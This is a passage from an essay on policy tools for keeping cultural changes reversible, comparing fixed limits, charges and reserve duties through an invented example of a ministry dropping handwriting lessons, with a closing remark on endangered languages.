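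In the invented example, the fixed limit would stop the ministry from dropping handwriting lessons without a reserve, because the chance of bringing them back would be only 20%. That is right with the original figures. But if the benefit over the first ten years were $500 million, dropping the lessons without a reserve would be worth $532 million, far more than waiting, and the limit would still forbid it.

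Dropping the lessons would be worth $280 million if they could certainly be brought back for free, but it is worth only $132 million with a 20% chance of bringing them back at a cost of $50 million. The price would be the difference, $148 million. Charging it makes sense if the decision-maker would otherwise assume that the lessons could easily come back. If the ministry has already allowed for the difficulty, the charge counts it twice and turns a gain of $132 million into a loss of $16 million. Mäler warns that a subsidy for keeping options open can cause the same distortion.

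A price is also hard to divide among schools. With 10,000 schools, an equal share would be $14,800 each. But the first school to drop handwriting hardly affects the country's ability to bring it back, while the loss of handwriting at one of the last few schools with experienced teachers affects it greatly. The charge should start near zero and rise steeply as those teachers become scarce.

The duty works best for handwriting. A reserve that costs $30 million lets most pupils have the extra time now and leaves a good chance of returning to handwriting later. It would not need to start at full size, because millions of adults can still write by hand. The main risk is neglect, since an unused reserve is easy to cut when budgets are tight. The ministry could reduce that risk by testing the reserve every few years, for example by having the reserve's teachers bring a class of beginners to an agreed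 standard.

For most cultural changes, the duty is a better starting point than the fixed limit. A price is useful where many separate decisions gradually use up a shared ability to go back. A fixed limit suits a few imminent losses that no later payment could compensate for, such as the death of the last fluent speaker of an unrecorded language. Even then, the limit should require the government to offer to record the speaker and pay an apprentice to learn from them, while leaving families free to speak whatever language they like at home.
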